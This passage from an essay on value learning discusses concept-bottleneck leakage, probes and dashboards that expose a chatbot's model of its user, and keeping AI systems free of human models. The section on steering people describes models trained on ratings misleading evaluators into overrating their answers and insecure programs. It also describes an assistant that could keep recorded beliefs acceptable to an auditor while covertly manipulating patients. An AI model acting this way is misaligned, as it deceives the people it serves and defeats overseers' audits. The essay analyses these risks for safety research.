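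*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. In a test with only 22 labelled concepts, a model limited to those concepts identified bird species from photographs correctly 48% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled variables was right 73% of the time and estimated the labelled concepts almost as well. It also responded properly to corrections, because its training had penalised mistakes it still made when given the correct values of all the concepts.

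This reply is good, and it probably applies even more strongly to people than to birds. No list of beliefs and desires will cover every habit and mood that affects whether Ruth turns up on Thursday. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model can be explained only in part, but points out that removing the leakage doesn't explain what the concepts leave out either. The remedy is difficult to apply to value learning because it requires correct labels during training. Experts can label the colour of a bird's wings, but nobody has a reliable record of what thousands of patients believed.

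Familiar words may also make reviewers too trusting. Nobody seems to have tested this with labelled beliefs and desires, but studies of other kinds of explanation offer some evidence. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. A nurse reviewing forty cancellations might find "wants to stop treatment" so natural that she approves the cancellation without asking how the assistant knows.

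### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

Developers could instead train a black-box model in the usual way and look afterwards for how it represents the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with Llama 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. They used probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they had no suitable labelled conversations, they trained the probes on conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. The probes were 94–98% accurate on similar conversations that were not used in training.

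A dashboard beside the chat showed the model's current estimate of each user attribute and its confidence in that estimate. Users could also set an attribute to a chosen value, which shifted the model's activations to match and changed its answers. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

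Chen and colleagues then tested the dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). The dashboard could be useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, so he could see which assumption to correct.

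The dashboard's effects on trust were mixed. Ten people linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it modeled them. That trust may be misplaced, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still give them bad medical advice. But the dashboard also gave people good reasons to distrust the chatbot. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said this made her sad.

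Probes may work less well in practice than their high scores on invented conversations suggest. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes trained on messages with explicit clues about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations.

Their own method uses real conversations, so it doesn't need invented users. One copy of a language model processes a conversation, and the method compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second copy receives only those numbers and must answer multiple-choice questions about the user the same way the model does when given the whole conversation. Probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.66–0.68 on natural conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's beliefs about the user, which may be false.

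People can also edit the 128 numbers. With Llama 3.1, edits aimed at one attribute changed the model's answers about it 78% of the time, compared with 21% for similar edits to the original activations. But the edits to the 128 numbers also changed its answers about the other attributes 37% of the time, so a user who corrected the model's estimate of her education might also change its estimate of her age.

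Other researchers want to let people ask open questions about a model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that compresses a model's activations into a small set of active concepts. A second language model then uses these concepts to answer questions about the first one's behaviour. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror. A user might ask why her assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks. The tool would show that the assistant had inferred a chronic illness from a passing remark about a symptom, and would let her change that inference.

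This would be close to what the nurse had, and it would also show the evidence for the inference. Reading a system after training also lets people add new questions without building a new model. But the dashboard covers only demographic traits, and the other method adds traits such as how much the user trusts AI. Neither produces an explanation of the form "she wants X because she believes Y". To find the misunderstanding about the scan, someone would first have to think of building a probe for it.

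### Using the model to steer people

A hospital that wanted a shorter waiting list could use the assistant's model of Ruth to find a belief that would make her cancel, then choose a message likely to produce that belief. The assistant used almost the same calculation, with a different goal, to discover her misunderstanding.

Lang and Forré's formulas have the same double use. Subtracting the true value from the rating gives

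Σ (εᵢ(o) − λᵢ(ξ)) × Rᵢ,

which is how much better a behaviour looks to the rater than it really is. A system that wants to serve her can use this to discount her mistakes. A system that wants high ratings can look for the behaviours where the difference is largest, such as programs with vulnerabilities that she won't notice.

Explicit labels probably make deliberate manipulation easier, because the manipulator doesn't have to find out what someone believes and wants. But hiding the labels would not prevent manipulation, since the language model that Moore and colleagues tested persuaded people without finding out much about them. Ordinary training on ratings can also produce manipulation, even when nobody gives the model a labelled account of the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained this way misled evaluators with limited time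 or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs.

Labels could also make manipulation easier to detect. If the assistant records what it expects Ruth to believe after each message, an auditor can compare this with what the assistant takes to be true. If a message is expected to make her beliefs less accurate and more convenient for the hospital, the auditor should investigate it. With a black box trained to reduce the waiting list, the auditor might notice more patients cancelling but would have no record of how the messages were meant to work.

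This check can miss manipulation that doesn't rely on false beliefs. The hospital could send Ruth three reminders a day until she gave up, or tell her only the true facts that make the appointment seem pointless. The check is also vulnerable to leakage. If developers penalised the assistant for every message the auditor flagged, it might learn to keep the recorded beliefs acceptable while using unlabelled information to steer people. The records are more trustworthy if auditors use them to investigate the system and developers don't train on the results.

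### Leaving people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model people at all. They imagine engineers testing an advanced AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Before building anything, the engineers run it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the system has no model of people, this is fairly good evidence that the designs are sensible. But if its developers gave it a model of what people approve of, the designs may look sensible because the system has fitted them to the same kind of human judgement that the engineers use to check them.

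Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, or might contain parts that pursue their own goals, since people do. But they admit that human models are difficult to avoid. A transport system is for people, so it is hard to describe the task of designing one without saying something about them, and abstract puzzles still contain traces of whoever set them.

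Their argument about checking is strongest where engineers can measure success without relying on anyone's impression, for example by timing the trains. Value learning can't follow their advice completely, because its purpose is to find out what people want. Designers could still limit which parts of a system have access to the human model. The hospital's scheduling program can match rooms to staff without information about Ruth's beliefs. The part that writes to her could work without predictions of how she will respond to different wordings, which would make it harder to optimise a letter to get her to cancel.

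This separation would be incomplete if a language model wrote the letters, because it would already have learned a good deal about people from its training text. The separation could also make the letters less effective. A writer told that Ruth thought her scan was clear could begin by correcting that belief. Without that information, it might send her a standard reminder, which she would ignore for the same reason she cancelled.
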